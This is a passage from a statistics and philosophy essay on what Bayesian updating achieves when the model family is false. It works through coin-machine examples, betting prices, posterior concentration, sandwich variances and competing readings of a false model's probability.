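By Doob's theorem, the analyst is certain beforehand that if she presses the button forever, her posterior will eventually concentrate on the correct θ. Gelman and Shalizi reduce the conditions to two. The prior must not exclude the truth, and the data must be rich enough for some method of estimation to find it eventually. The two-member family meets the second condition because the proportion of heads converges to 0.3 under one member and 0.7 under the other. After each press, her posterior probability for θ = 0.7 is her best estimate of a number that equals 1 if θ is 0.7 and 0 if θ is 0.3. Because the infinite sequence of results determines that number, estimates of this kind converge to it.

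If the real chance is 0.7, the sequences on which the posterior goes wrong have probability zero under the real process too, so she is right to be certain. If the real chance is 0.5, the machine is sure to produce one of the sequences she has ruled out.

The British statistician I. J. Good published a theorem in 1967 about whether to look at evidence before acting. If looking costs nothing and leaves the same acts available, an agent who will condition on the evidence never expects to do worse by looking. Write X for the evidence and u(a) for the utility of act a. Then

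E[ maxₐ E(u(a) | X) ] ≥ maxₐ E[u(a)]

The right-hand side is what she expects from the best act she could choose now. She could still choose that act after seeing X, whatever its value, so being free to choose another cannot lower the average.

Suppose a shop sells one-pound tickets on the second press for 55 pence, and she may look at the first press for free before deciding. If she doesn't look, she values the ticket at 50 pence and keeps her money. If she looks, she values the ticket at 58 pence after a head and buys it, but she doesn't buy after a tail. By her own probabilities, she therefore expects to gain 1.5 pence on average by looking. In fact the ticket is always worth 50 pence, so she loses 5 pence each time she buys, and looking leaves her 2.5 pence worse off on average.

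### Procedures that no other procedure dominates

Wald's theorem is about whole procedures and doesn't judge them by anyone's prior. A procedure's risk at θ is its average loss when the data come from the member of the family with that θ. One procedure dominates another if its risk is no higher at any θ in the family and is lower at some θ. Wald proved that, under technical conditions, every undominated procedure is Bayesian for some prior or is a limit of such procedures. Conversely, if the family is finite, a Bayesian procedure whose prior gives every member some weight is undominated.

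The comparison covers only the members of the family. Suppose, for example, that three people must each state a probability of heads for the second press after seeing the first, under the squared penalty used earlier. The Bayesian analyst states 0.58 after a head and 0.42 after a tail. A cautious colleague moves half as far from 0.5, to 0.54 or 0.46, and another always states 0.5.

| Procedure | Average penalty if the chance is 0.3 or 0.7 | Average penalty if the chance is 0.5 |
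|---|---|---|
| Update by Bayes' rule | 0.2436 | 0.2564 |
| Move half as far | 0.2452 | 0.2516 |
| Always state 0.5 | 0.2500 | 0.2500 |

Updating by Bayes' rule dominates the other two procedures within the family of two, but it has the highest penalty of the three on the real machine. So someone who discards a procedure because Wald's theorem doesn't support it may be discarding the best one available.

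The analyst's procedure remains undominated even if we add 0.5 to the list of possible chances. It is the only procedure that minimizes the average of the penalties at 0.3 and 0.7, so any other must do worse at one of them. This part of Wald's guarantee therefore holds even when the family is false, but it is of little use to her, because it depends on her procedure doing well on machines she doesn't have.

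### A guarantee that holds for every sequence

One guarantee needs no true model at all. Suppose the analyst states a probability before each press, and her penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability she gave to the result. Her total penalty over a sequence x is then −log m(x), where m(x) is the probability of the whole sequence under her prior and family. The inequality behind a grain of truth, with a weight of one half on each member, gives

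−log m(x) ≤ −log f(x; θ) + log 2

for both values of θ. However long she plays, her total penalty can never exceed that of the better member by more than log 2, or about 0.69. This is true of every sequence, including one that an opponent designs to embarrass her. Grünwald and van Ommen (2017), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, trace a general version to Andrew Barron, which bounds the average penalty for any model with independent observations.

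The success reading is therefore too strong if "good results" means predicting about as well as the best member of the family, as measured by this score. But the best member may predict poorly. Over 10,000 presses of the machine, either member's expected total penalty is about 872 higher than that of someone who knows the chance is 0.5. The bound also doesn't apply to other ways of scoring predictions.

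### Why the posterior gathers on the closest model

In 1966 the statistician Robert Berk worked out where a posterior goes if the family is false. The reason is easiest to see with two members, θ₁ and θ₂, and independent observations. By Bayes' rule,

log posterior odds = log prior odds + Σ log( f(xᵢ; θ₁) / f(xᵢ; θ₂) )

Each observation adds one term to the sum. By the law of large numbers, the average term approaches its expected value under the data-generating process g, which is KL(g, f₂) − KL(g, f₁). If θ₁ is closer to g, this difference is positive, and the odds on θ₁ grow exponentially with the number of observations. As long as the prior on θ₁ is not zero, it contributes only a fixed amount, which eventually stops mattering. With larger families, the posterior similarly concentrates around the closest model, under conditions that rule out some exceptional cases.

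If the machine's real chance of heads is 0.6, for instance, the closest model is θ = 0.7. A typical hundred presses contain 60 heads and 40 tails, which gives odds of (7/3)²⁰, or about 23 million to 1, in favour of 0.7. The analyst is then willing to pay almost 70 pence for a ticket worth 60, and more data only make her more confident in the wrong model.

"Closest" can also mislead, because here it means having the lowest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth. Suppose the real chance of heads is 0.1, and the family contains only 0.001 and 0.3. The posterior concentrates on 0.3, although 0.001 is nearer to 0.1 in ordinary distance and would have a lower squared penalty. The divergence heavily penalizes 0.001 because it makes heads a one-in-a-thousand event, when they come up once in ten presses. Gelman and Shalizi likewise warn that the closest model may give inaccurate values for the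 quantities a scientist cares about and may not even predict best.

### Ten thousand presses

If the real chance of heads is 0.5, the two members are equally close to it and the average term is zero. Each head multiplies the odds on 0.7 by 7/3, and each tail divides them by 7/3. The log odds are therefore 0.847 times the surplus of heads over tails, and the surplus is a random walk that moves up or down by one with equal probability.

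The posterior moves away from one half, even though the data favour neither member in the long run, because the surplus of heads over tails follows a random walk. After 10,000 presses this surplus has a standard deviation of 100. A surplus of exactly 100 means 5,050 heads and 4,950 tails, an unremarkable result for a fair machine, but the odds on 0.7 are then (7/3)¹⁰⁰ to 1, or about 10³⁷ to 1. Roughly a third of all such runs end with odds at least this extreme, in one direction or the other. If the chance really were 0.7, the expected number of heads would be 7,000, and 5,050 would be more than 40 standard deviations too low. This poor fit doesn't affect the posterior, because 0.3 fits even worse and the model contains no third candidate.

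The analyst is less likely to hold a moderate opinion as the data accumulate. Her posterior for 0.7 lies between 1 and 99 per cent only if the numbers of heads and tails differ by five or fewer, which happens in about 38 per cent of runs of 100 presses, 13 per cent of runs of 1,000 and 4 per cent of runs of 10,000. Her certainty doesn't last, because the difference between heads and tails keeps returning to zero, which puts her back at even odds. Over an endless run, she becomes almost certain of each member in turn, infinitely often. Berk had already noted that a posterior can behave this way if several models are tied as the closest to the truth.

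Yang and Zhu (2018), in *The good, the bad, and the ugly*, call the same pattern the fair-coin paradox. In their example the coin is fair and the candidate probabilities of heads are 0.4 and 0.6. They also break the tie by replacing 0.4 with 0.42, so that the less wrong model must eventually win. In samples of 1,000 tosses, however, the more wrong model still gets a posterior probability above 99 per cent about 15 per cent of the time, and it does so in more than 1 per cent of samples at every size from 36 tosses to 11,611. In their words, the method "becomes overconfident before it becomes reliable". This happens only when the candidates err in opposite directions. If they are 0.4 and 0.42, the better one wins without such reversals.

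Yang and Zhu studied coins to explain a problem in biology. Researchers who reconstruct evolutionary trees from genetic sequences often find posterior probabilities near 100 per cent. The first Bayesian analysis of this kind gave a tree of the great apes a probability of 0.9999 from 739 positions in the sequence. That tree was reasonable, but in other cases researchers who analysed the same data under different models of how sequences evolve have found strong support for conflicting trees, at most one of which can be right. Yang and Zhu suggest that comparing models that are about equally wrong may be a major cause. This seems plausible, although their theory covers only independent observations.

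### A spread that misstates the uncertainty

A posterior can concentrate around the right value and still be too narrow. With a smooth family and a large sample, it is approximately a bell curve around the maximum likelihood estimate, the value of θ that makes the data most probable. If the family is correctly specified, the curve's width matches how much the estimate varies between data sets, so a 95 per cent interval contains the right value in about 95 per cent of data sets. As Jewson reports, Bas Kleijn and Aad van der Vaart showed in 2012 that the posterior is still approximately a bell curve when the family is false, but its width generally doesn't match the variation in the estimate.

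For a single parameter, let θ* be the closest model and s(x) the slope of log f(x; θ) at θ*. Let A be the average curvature of log f at θ*, with its sign reversed so that it is positive, and let B be the variance of s(x). Both averages are over the real process. For n independent observations,

variance of the posterior ≈ 1 / (nA)

variance of the estimate ≈ B / (nA²)

With several parameters, A and B are matrices and the second formula becomes A⁻¹BA⁻¹/n. Statisticians call it the sandwich formula because B lies between two copies of A⁻¹. If the family is correctly specified, A equals B and the two formulas are equal.

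Suppose the analyst now allows every chance from 0 to 1 but still assumes independent presses. Her new machine generates a fair result on every odd-numbered press but, because of a fault, repeats it on the next. Each pair is then one observation, either two heads or two tails. At θ = 0.5 the slope of the log likelihood is 4 or −4, so B is 16, while A is 8. After 10,000 presses, or 5,000 pairs, the posterior has a standard deviation of 0.005, but the real standard deviation of the estimate is about 0.0071. Because she has counted every result twice, her 95 per cent intervals contain the long-run frequency of heads only about 83 per cent of the time.

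Her posterior can also be too wide. If the second press of each pair always gives the opposite of the first, exactly half the results in any even number of presses are heads. The sandwich variance is then zero, but her posterior is as wide as before.

In 2013 the econometrician Ulrich Müller showed that an analyst who wants decisions about θ* to have low average loss across repeated data sets can generally do better than use her posterior. In large samples, she should generally replace it with a bell curve that has the same centre and the sandwich variance. This is a clear case of a non-Bayesian distribution beating the posterior, but Müller's standard of success takes θ* as the target. For the faulty machine, θ* is the long-run frequency of heads, which she may well want to know. In other problems, she would need a reason to care about θ*.

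### A regression that gets worse with more data

The machine has only two outcomes, and it is easy to see what the family is missing. In the longer first version of their paper, Grünwald and van Ommen (2014) found a similar failure in linear regression, one of the most common tools in statistics. Linear regression models a quantity Y as a weighted sum of other quantities, called covariates, plus noise that follows a bell curve. The standard model assumes that the noise has the same variance at all values of the covariates.

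They simulated data with 50 covariates, of which only the first four matter, each with a weight of 0.1. In one experiment the standard model was correct, with a noise variance of 1/40. In the other, they tossed a fair coin for each data point. On one result they set all the covariates and Y to zero, and on the other they generated the point as before but with a noise variance of 1/20. The average noise variance is therefore still 1/40, and the model family still contains the correct weights. The only false assumption is that the noise variance is the same for every point. The points at zero look harmless because they lie exactly on the line the analyst is trying to find.

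Grünwald and van Ommen averaged the results over 30 runs. When the model was correct, Bayesian updating did very well by every measure they used. When the model was false, the posterior favoured models with far too many covariates, predicted badly, and underestimated its own errors. Up to about a hundred observations, its average squared error was about three times that of the best member of the family. It recovered later, but recovery took many more observations with 100 covariates available than with 50. They suspect that with infinitely many covariates it would never recover, though in the 2017 version they stress that experiments of this kind can't prove it.

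These results are consistent with Barron's guarantee, though they seem to conflict with it. The posterior averages over many complicated models whose predictions nearly agree at zero and differ elsewhere. The averaged prediction is therefore very precise at zero, where half the data lie, and its low logarithmic penalty there makes up for its errors at other points. For a while, its total penalty is even lower than that of the best single member. No member of the family can match this average, because each member's variance is the same at every point. Grünwald and van Ommen conclude that ordinary Bayesian updating is fine for someone who cares about the logarithmic penalty. Someone who wants a small squared error needs another method, and Grünwald and van Ommen get good results with a learning rate below 1, which gives the data less weight relative to the prior.

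Several standard non-Bayesian methods of choosing a model, including common forms of cross-validation, also performed badly on these data, which limits what one can infer about Bayes' rule in particular. Grünwald and van Ommen also call their own design "evilly chosen", although the same effects appear on a smaller scale if the points at zero vary slightly instead of being exactly zero.

### Moving only part of the way

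Bervoets, Faure and Renou (2024), in *Non-Bayesian Learning in Misspecified Models*, study an agent who updates more cautiously. Let qₙ be the agent's probabilities for the candidate models after n observations, and B(qₙ, xₙ₊₁) what Bayes' rule would make of them after the next one. The agent adopts

qₙ₊₁ = (1 − γₙ₊₁) qₙ + γₙ₊₁ B(qₙ, xₙ₊₁)

If γ is 1, this is Bayes' rule. If γ is one half, the agent moves halfway, like the cautious colleague in the table.

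Their main theorem assumes that the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution, with finitely many possible outcomes and finitely many candidates. Each candidate gives every outcome a positive probability, and the agent starts with some weight on each candidate. The agent chooses in advance weights γₙ that shrink towards zero. These must add up to infinity, so that the agent never effectively stops learning, and the sum of exp(−c/γₙ) must be finite for every positive c, so that they shrink fast enough for chance fluctuations to die out. The sequences 1/n and 1/√n both qualify. Under these conditions, the agent's predictive distribution converges to the closest *mixture* of the candidates, whereas a Bayesian's converges to the closest single candidate, provided only one candidate is closest.

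The machine suits this rule because a chance of 0.5 is an equal mixture of 0.3 and 0.7. The cautious agent ends up with half of the weight on each and predicts correctly without considering a fair machine. With weights of 1/√n, the agent's price for a ticket on the next head is typically within about a penny and a half of 50 pence after 10,000 presses. But convergence can be slow. With weights of 1/n, nearly a quarter of an early error remains after 10,000 presses.

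Bervoets and colleagues illustrate the theorem with an agent studying diet, sleep and health. In reality, diet affects sleep and both affect health. The agent's candidates are all false because they treat diet and sleep as independent, but a mixture of them can still make diet and sleep correlated. If one candidate makes good diet and good sleep both common and another makes both rare, someone who mixes the two will expect a person who eats well to sleep well too. The cautious agent can therefore learn the correct pattern, while a Bayesian who settles on one candidate cannot.

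An agent can predict well without having good beliefs about which candidate is right. Bervoets and colleagues describe an agent who uses a series of signals to learn which of two states holds. A high signal has a probability of 2/3 in the true state and 1/3 in the other, but the agent thinks these probabilities are 1/10 and 9/10. The Bayesian becomes certain of the wrong state, while the cautious agent ends up assigning the right one a probability of 7/24. If the agent instead thinks the probabilities are 9/10 and 1/10, the Bayesian learns the right state and the cautious agent assigns it only 17/24. Caution helps in this example only if the agent is wrong about which state makes a high signal more likely.

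The cautious rule also breaks dynamic consistency. An analyst who plans to move half as far after a head will value a ticket on a second head at 54 pence, although her earlier preferences imply 58. A bookmaker can use the same scheme as before to take a sure 2 pence from her. She is still the better of the two at predicting the real machine.

### A population that is sure to lose

Catonini and Lanzani, in *A Dutch-book trap for misspecification*, study when a false model can lead to a sure loss. In their setting, an agent makes discoveries about an underlying state and accepts or refuses a bet on the state after each one. The state determines the real probabilities of the discoveries. They prove that an agent who updates by Bayes' rule whenever it applies can't be made to lose for certain, even if its likelihoods are wrong, as long as it doesn't treat as possible a state that the evidence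 really excludes. This agrees with the earlier argument about Dutch books.

The result changes if the losses are averages. Suppose a hall contains one of two machines, either A, which gives heads with probability 0.4, or B, which gives heads with probability 0.6. A large crowd of analysts thinks A and B equally probable but mistakenly believes that the chances of heads are 0.3 and 0.7. Each analyst presses the button once, privately. Those who see heads then give B a probability of 0.7, and those who see tails give A a probability of 0.7. A bookmaker offers each analyst a bet on the machine they favour, which wins £1 if they are right and loses £2 if they are wrong. Each analyst expects to gain 10 pence, so they all accept.

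If the machine is B, 60 per cent of the crowd see a head and win £1, while 40 per cent see a tail and lose £2, so the average loss is 20 pence. The average loss is the same if the machine is A. The crowd as a whole is therefore practically certain to lose, although any one member may win. Analysts who knew the correct chances would give the machine they favour a probability of only 0.6 and refuse the bet. Catonini and Lanzani prove that every error about the likelihoods exposes a population to some scheme of this kind. To be safe, its members must use the correct likelihoods and start from the same prior, or from the same ranked list of priors if some discoveries had probability zero.

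This makes the success reading precise, but the scheme needs a better-informed opponent. The bookmaker who exploited inconsistent prices knew nothing about the machine, while this one has to know roughly how often people see heads on A and on B. The scheme is most dangerous for people who never compare results. A single analyst who meets many such halls also loses on average, but if she keeps records, she will see that the frequencies of heads are nearer to 0.4 and 0.6.

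### Knowledge that the agent lacks

A defender of Bayes' rule can object that these comparisons all use information the analyst doesn't have. Anyone who knows that the chance is 0.5 can design a procedure that does well at 0.5. The analyst gives that possibility no weight, and Greaves and Wallace proved that conditioning has the highest expected accuracy of any available plan by her own probabilities. If she gives the possibility some weight, she should include it in her prior and condition as usual.

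The objection succeeds against the comparison in the table. Moving half as far is better than Bayes' rule if the chance of a head is 0.5 and worse if it is 0.3 or 0.7, so the choice depends on how probable a fair machine is. An analyst who gives a fair machine a probability above one quarter, and splits the rest equally, should prefer moving half as far to updating within the family of two. She would do better still to apply Bayes' rule to her full opinion, which includes the fair machine. If she gives a fair machine a probability of one half, then after one head her probability of another is 0.54. The cautious colleague reached the same number, so in this case the supposedly non-Bayesian rule amounts to conditioning from a wider prior.

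This objection is less successful against the theorem of Bervoets and colleagues. Their agent never uses the real process and chooses the weights before seeing any data. If the process meets the theorem's conditions, the agent's predictions end up at least as close to it as those of any single candidate, because a single candidate also counts as a mixture. The agent need only suspect that the list of candidates is incomplete. However, the agent gives up speed if one of the candidates is correct, and the theorem doesn't apply if the presses influence one another.

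The defender can answer that a Bayesian could have started with all the mixtures. Bervoets and colleagues point out that she would reach the same limit, given a suitable prior. This is easy for the machine, where she need only spread her prior over every chance from 0.3 to 0.7. For the regression, she would need a model in which the noise can follow any mixture of bell curves, however many, and Grünwald and van Ommen consider that impractical. The defender's answer therefore assumes that the agent can write down everything she thinks possible and calculate with it, and many people use a working model because they can't do this.

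In the regression experiments, methods with a lower learning rate did far better than ordinary updating when the model was false, and slightly worse in the main experiment when it was correct. An analyst who couldn't tell whether her model was correct would therefore have had good reason to choose them for data like these. Grünwald and van Ommen mention later work in which their method clearly beat ordinary updating on several real data sets. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show how common such cases are.

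The agent sometimes does have the relevant knowledge. Grünwald and van Ommen discuss a family much like the analyst's, with chances of 0.2 and 0.8 when the real chance is 0.5. They observe that its posterior returns to even odds far more often than someone who believed the family would expect. The analyst can count such returns from the record alone. If the chance of heads is either 0.3 or 0.7, heads and tails should draw level only 1.5 times on average, even over an endless run. On a fair machine, they draw level about 79 times on average in the first 10,000 presses. An analyst who is certain that the chance is either 0.3 or 0.7 can only attribute this to extraordinary luck, while one who never believed that can take it as a reason to ignore odds of 10³⁷ to 1.

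## What the probability of a model known to be false can mean

An analyst who never believed that the machine's chance of heads is 0.3 or 0.7 can still calculate odds of 10³⁷ to 1 in favour of 0.7, but it is hard to say what those odds mean. Vassend (2018), in *New Semantics for Bayesian Inference*, calls this the interpretive problem. Bayesians usually interpret the probability of a hypothesis as the probability that it is true, yet scientists often study hypotheses they know are false.

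Under the rules of probability, this mismatch is a contradiction. If the analyst knows that the chance is neither 0.3 nor 0.7, her probability for each value must be zero, and no run of heads can raise it. So the one half she assigns to each model is not her probability that the model is true. She could set aside part of what she knows for the calculation, but Vassend points out that she would then have to say which part, and on what principle.

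This problem is common in science. Vassend's main example is a formula, based on physically impossible idealizations, that meteorologists use to relate a tropical storm's lowest pressure to its highest wind speed. Linguists who reconstruct family trees of languages assume that a language splits instantly and that its branches never influence each other again. Some statisticians answer that models are neither true nor false, and recommend stating odds between them instead of probabilities. Vassend replies, reasonably, that odds of 5 to 1 between two such models need as much explanation as a probability does.

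Savage's theorem gives probabilities to events that a person can bet on. So for any proposed meaning of a false model's probability, we can ask which event the probability belongs to, and whether conditioning on the data gives that event the same probability as the working model does.

### The probability that a model is the closest

Perhaps giving a false model a probability of 0.7 means giving a probability of 0.7 to its being the closest to the truth of the models considered. One false model can be closer to the truth than another, so the analyst can divide her probability between them without contradiction. Walker (2013), who also co-wrote the claim about Savage's axioms, defends the use of Bayes' rule with a false model in *Bayesian inference with misspecified models*. De Blasi writes in *Discussion on article "Bayesian inference with misspecified models" by Stephen G. Walker* that,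 on this view, the prior conveys information about the closest parameter value and a long-run result like Berk's validates the update.

For the machine, 0.7 is closer than 0.3 exactly when the real chance of heads is above 0.5. If the analyst thinks the order of the presses is uninformative, this is the event that heads make up more than half of the results in the long run. It is a proper event, and she can set a price for a bet on it. But to update that price by Bayes' rule, she needs the probability of the data given that 0.7 is closer. The family instead gives her the probability of the data given that the chance *is* 0.7, and 0.7 would also be closer if the chance were 0.51 or 0.99.

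Suppose that her real belief about the chance is uniform from 0 to 1. Given that 0.7 is closer, the chance is equally likely to be anywhere from 0.5 to 1, and her probability for a head on the first press is 0.75. After a first head, and under the same condition, her probability for a second rises to 7/9, or about 0.78, because a head is more likely under the higher chances in that range. Under the model with θ = 0.7, the presses are independent and both probabilities are 0.7.

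Vassend makes the same objection in general terms, using a coin as his example. The statement that 0.3 is the best value for a coin's bias doesn't imply any probabilities for the tosses, and there is no reason to expect the tosses to be independent given that statement. He argues that Bayes' rule therefore cannot combine the prior and the likelihood in Walker's proposal, because the prior is about which value is closest, while the likelihood assumes that a value is true. He adds that Walker is aware of the difficulty.

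The size of the error is easy to calculate. Write p for the real chance. After 7 heads and 3 tails, conditioning gives

P(0.7 is closer | data) = ∫ p⁷(1 − p)³ dp from 0.5 to 1, divided by the same integral from 0 to 1 ≈ 0.887

The working model gives 0.7⁷ × 0.3³ / (0.7⁷ × 0.3³ + 0.3⁷ × 0.7³), which is 0.967. The two answers correspond to odds of about 8 to 1 and 30 to 1.

| Record | Probability that 0.7 is closer, by conditioning | Posterior for 0.7 in the working model |
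|---|---|---|
| 7 heads in 10 presses | 0.887 | 0.967 |
| 52 heads in 100 | 0.65 | 0.967 |
| 5,002 heads in 10,000 | 0.52 | 0.967 |
| 5,050 heads in 10,000 | 0.84 | practically 1 |

The first three records have the same surplus of four heads, so they give the same working posterior. But a surplus of four in 10,000 presses is almost no evidence about whether heads will stay above half in the long run, so conditioning on it barely changes the probability that they will.

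Savage's argument supports the middle column. If the analyst plans to use the working figure as her price for a bet on closeness, she is planning to go against her earlier preferences, and a bookmaker can profit. Before the first press, she sells him a ticket for 88.7 pence that pays one pound if 0.7 is closer. The sale is called off unless exactly seven of the first ten presses are heads. If they are, she follows her plan and buys the ticket back for 96.7 pence, losing 8 pence. Her uniform belief makes every number of heads from 0 to 10 equally probable, so she also stakes 0.7 pence on exactly seven heads at 10 to 1. With both bets in place, she loses about 0.7 pence whatever happens.

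One might hope that some other belief about the machine would bring the two columns together. It turns out that two presses are enough to rule this out, for anyone who thinks their order is uninformative. Suppose her prior probability that 0.7 is closer is one half, and the working posterior matches her conditional probability after every possible record of one or two presses. Let a be the average chance of heads given that 0.7 is closer, and b the average given that 0.3 is closer. A head must multiply the odds by 7/3 and a tail by 3/7, so

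a/b = 7/3 and (1 − a)/(1 − b) = 3/7

which gives a = 0.7 and b = 0.3. Two heads must multiply the odds by 49/9, and a head followed by a tail must leave them unchanged. These two conditions fix the average of the *squared* chance at 0.49 in the first case and 0.09 in the second. Those are the squares of 0.7 and 0.3, so there is no spread around either average. She must be certain that the chance is exactly 0.3 or 0.7. For this family, then, reading the posterior as a probability of closeness justifies the working update only for someone who believes that the family is true, and she had no need of the new reading.

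In practice the two methods often agree. With a uniform belief about the chance of heads, the analyst gives a probability of only about 2 per cent to a count within 100 of 5,000. For counts outside that range, conditioning gives one of the two models a probability of at least 97 per cent, and the working model favours the same one. Walker's appeal to the long run is correct if there is a single closest model. It establishes where the posterior will end up, but not that the analyst should bet on the probabilities it gives along the way.

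### A different likelihood

One response to a bad likelihood is to look for a better one. Hoff and Wakefield (2012) reply to Walker in *Bayesian sandwich posteriors for pseudo-true parameters*. They suggest making probability statements only about quantities on which one has real information. In their simplest example, a researcher knows the variance of some measurements and has an opinion about the population mean, but no opinion about the shape of the distribution. She can use only the average of the measurements as her data. The average follows roughly a bell curve whatever the shape of the distribution, and the centre of the closest bell curve is the population mean. Her posterior for that mean is then approximately an ordinary conditional probability, even though the population doesn't follow a bell curve.

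Hoff and Wakefield extend the idea to other working models. They treat the model's estimate as the data and use the sandwich formula, instead of the model, to describe how that estimate varies between samples. The middle part of the formula is unknown, so they give it a prior too. They tested the method on a regression in which the noise grew with the covariate while the working model assumed constant noise. With 500 observations, 95 per cent intervals from the working posterior contained the right slope in only 68 per cent of data sets, compared with 94 per cent for their method. With ten observations, plugging in an estimate of the unknown variance gave coverage of 65 to 69 per cent, while averaging over the variance gave 87 per cent with a flat prior on the coefficients. Adding weak but accurate prior information raised the 87 per cent to 95.

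This is the easiest way to connect with Savage while keeping the closest value as the target, because the likelihood is meant to be the probability of the data given that value. The connection is only approximate. The likelihood rests on three approximations, one supported by large-sample theory and two that Hoff and Wakefield call heuristic. The justification for updating also assumes that E is everything the agent has learned, so a researcher who has seen all the measurements but conditions only on their average is ignoring evidence, unless she thinks the rest is irrelevant to the mean.

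### Why the closest model may not matter

Even a correct probability that a model is closest is awkward to use in a decision. After 5,050 heads in 10,000 presses, the analyst with a uniform belief gives a probability of 0.84 that the 0.7 model is closer to the truth than the 0.3 model. If she uses 0.84 and 0.16 as the weights in the textbook formula for expected utility, she will value a ticket that pays one pound if the next press gives heads at 64 pence, even though her own probability of heads is 0.505. The formula is meant for models that might be true, and knowing which model is closest doesn't determine what the act is worth.

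Andrews, Barnhard and Carlson (2024), in *True and Pseudo-True Parameters*, find a similar problem in economics. One of their examples is a policymaker who sets a subsidy for some treatment, where the best subsidy equals the treatment's average effect on everyone. The usual model assumes that the effect is the same for each person. If it isn't, the value that fits best can be an average over only some of the people. To leave sampling error aside, they suppose that the policymaker knows the distribution of the data exactly, and they ask when a Bayesian would act as if the best-fitting value were the true one. (They measure fit by a weighted sum of squares, not by Kullback–Leibler divergence.)

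Within the class of priors they study, this happens only if the policymaker assumes from the start that the model's error is negligible. She must also keep believing that the error is as small as the data allow, even after the data have shown that the model is badly wrong. The result fails under seemingly small changes to the prior. Andrews and colleagues do use the best-fitting value as the centre of an interval that widens as the model fits worse. But the length of that interval reflects doubt about the model, which the working posterior leaves out.

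### Closeness as an attitude to the model

Vassend agrees that the proposition "this model is the best" cannot replace the model in Bayes' rule, but he still wants to interpret the probability in terms of closeness to the truth. On his verisimilitude interpretation, the probability attaches to the model itself and expresses a complex attitude to it, rather than a simple degree of belief in a complex proposition. He then rewrites the axioms of probability, replacing references to the true model with references to the model closest to the truth by some measure.

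Savage's approach leaves little room for this distinction. A bet that revealed the attitude would have to pay if the model turned out to be closest. It would therefore be a bet on the proposition that the model is closest, and the analyst would price it at 89 pence after 7 heads and 3 tails. Vassend suggests at the end of his paper, without arguing for it there, that the standard arguments for conditioning depend on reading probability as probability of truth. That seems to put the failure in the wrong place, because the arguments apply to the event "0.7 is closer" as they do to any other event the analyst can bet on. They don't support using the model's likelihood to update its probability.

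Nearness also depends on the model's purpose. In Vassend's storm example, a builder whose structure must survive high winds cares about a straight line's largest error. If the builder knows that wind speed responds only weakly to pressure, some steep lines cannot be closest by this measure, so they should get probability zero. If nearness instead means the *smallest* error anywhere on the line, steep lines do better, because they are more likely to cross the true curve somewhere. Vassend concludes that practical goals affect which probabilities are rational, contrary to what nearly all Bayesians assume.

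A family with chances of 0.001 and 0.3 shows the same effect. For an analyst with a uniform belief, the probability that 0.001 is closer is about 15 per cent by ordinary distance, but only about 6 per cent by Kullback–Leibler divergence. This doesn't seem to threaten the usual separation of belief from purpose, since her opinion about the machine is the same both times and her purpose only determines which of two events she asks about.

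Ilkka Niiniluoto, a philosopher who has worked on nearness to truth since the 1970s, replied to the proposal in *Vassend on Verisimilitude and Counterfactual Probabilities* (2021). He calls Vassend's intuition basically correct but finds that the technical details need elaboration and correction, and he recommends the tools in his earlier book, *Truthlikeness*. Ties are one detail that needs care. If the analyst gives a probability of 10 per cent to a fair machine and splits the rest equally between chances above and below 0.5, each of her two models has a probability of 0.55 of being at least as close to the truth as the other. These probabilities add up to 1.1, but the prior in Bayes' rule must add up to one.

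Niiniluoto's own method avoids reinterpreting probability. In another paper, Niiniluoto (2021), in *Approaching probabilistic laws*, starts with an ordinary belief about the true chance, conditions it on the data in the ordinary way, and then works out how far each false model can be expected to lie from the truth. One of his examples is in effect the machine. With a uniform prior and s heads in n presses, a guess q′ has a smaller expected divergence than a lower guess q exactly when

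log(q′/q) / log((1 − q)/(1 − q′)) > (n − s + 1)/(s + 1)

For 0.7 against 0.3 the left side is 1, so 0.7 is the better guess whenever heads outnumber tails. After 7 heads in 10 tosses, the expected divergence is 0.28 smaller for 0.7 than for 0.3. After 5,050 heads in 10,000 tosses, it is about 0.083 for 0.7 and 0.091 for 0.3. The two models are then almost equally bad, although the working posterior odds are 10³⁷ to 1 in favor of 0.7.

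Savage's argument covers every step of this calculation, because the only probability in it is the analyst's own. But she needs a belief about the true chance, which is easy to write down for the machine but not for a storm. Once she has that belief, she no longer needs the false models to make predictions, though she may still want the better one as a simple summary.

### Supposing that one of the models is true

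Another proposal keeps the model's likelihood and changes what the probabilities are conditional on. Sprenger (2019), in *Conditional Degree of Belief and Bayesian Inference*, sets out three statements that cannot all hold:

1. A positive probability for a hypothesis is someone's degree of belief that it is true.
2. The hypothesis belongs to a statistical model with several competing hypotheses.
3. That model is a strong idealization, and is likely or known to be false.

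He regards the second and third as plain facts about science and gives up the first. On his account, the posterior for θ = 0.7 is the degree of belief the analyst would have in that value if she supposed that one member of the family described the machine fully and correctly. He argues that a catch-all hypothesis would not help, because it would have to receive nearly all of the probability, leaving almost none for the models of interest.

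The likelihood is then the probability of the data on the supposition that a given member of the model is true. If a die is fair, the chance of two sixes in two rolls is 1/36, and Sprenger observes that this holds even if no perfectly fair die exists. Likewise, if the analyst supposes that the machine's chance of heads is 0.7, the probability of two heads in two tosses is 0.49. On the supposition that one of the two members produced the data, 0.967 is the right posterior probability after 7 heads and 3 tails.

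Savage's theorem supplies this probability only if she thinks the supposition could be true. Suppose she gives a probability of 1 per cent to the chance being exactly 0.3 or 0.7, split equally between the two, and spreads the other 99 per cent evenly from 0 to 1. She can then make a £1 bet on 0.7 against 0.3 that is called off if the chance is neither. Her preferences between such bets satisfy the axioms, and after 7 heads in 10 presses her fair price is 96.7 pence. After 5,050 heads in 10,000 presses it is practically £1. But this price is a poor guide to what she expects to happen, because she now gives a probability of less than one in 10³⁵⁰ to the bet going ahead.

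If she gives the supposition probability zero, the event is null in Savage's sense, and any price for such a bet fits her preferences equally well. Sprenger anticipates this case. He treats belief under a supposition as basic and rejects the definition of conditional probability as a ratio, partly because the ratio is undefined when the condition has probability zero. He may be right about how scientists reason, but Savage's derivation of conditional probabilities doesn't cover a supposition that makes no difference to any preference, so someone who wants hypothetical beliefs to obey Bayes' rule needs another argument.

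Vassend also considers supposition, and argues that it is equivalent to closeness. He uses David Lewis's account, which says that a statement about what would have been the case is true if it holds in the possible world most like ours where the supposition is true. The member of the family that is true in that world is the member closest to the truth in ours, provided that we measure similarity between worlds in a way that matches our measure of closeness. Sprenger describes the two approaches as compatible, and leaves open how to choose a prior within a supposed model.

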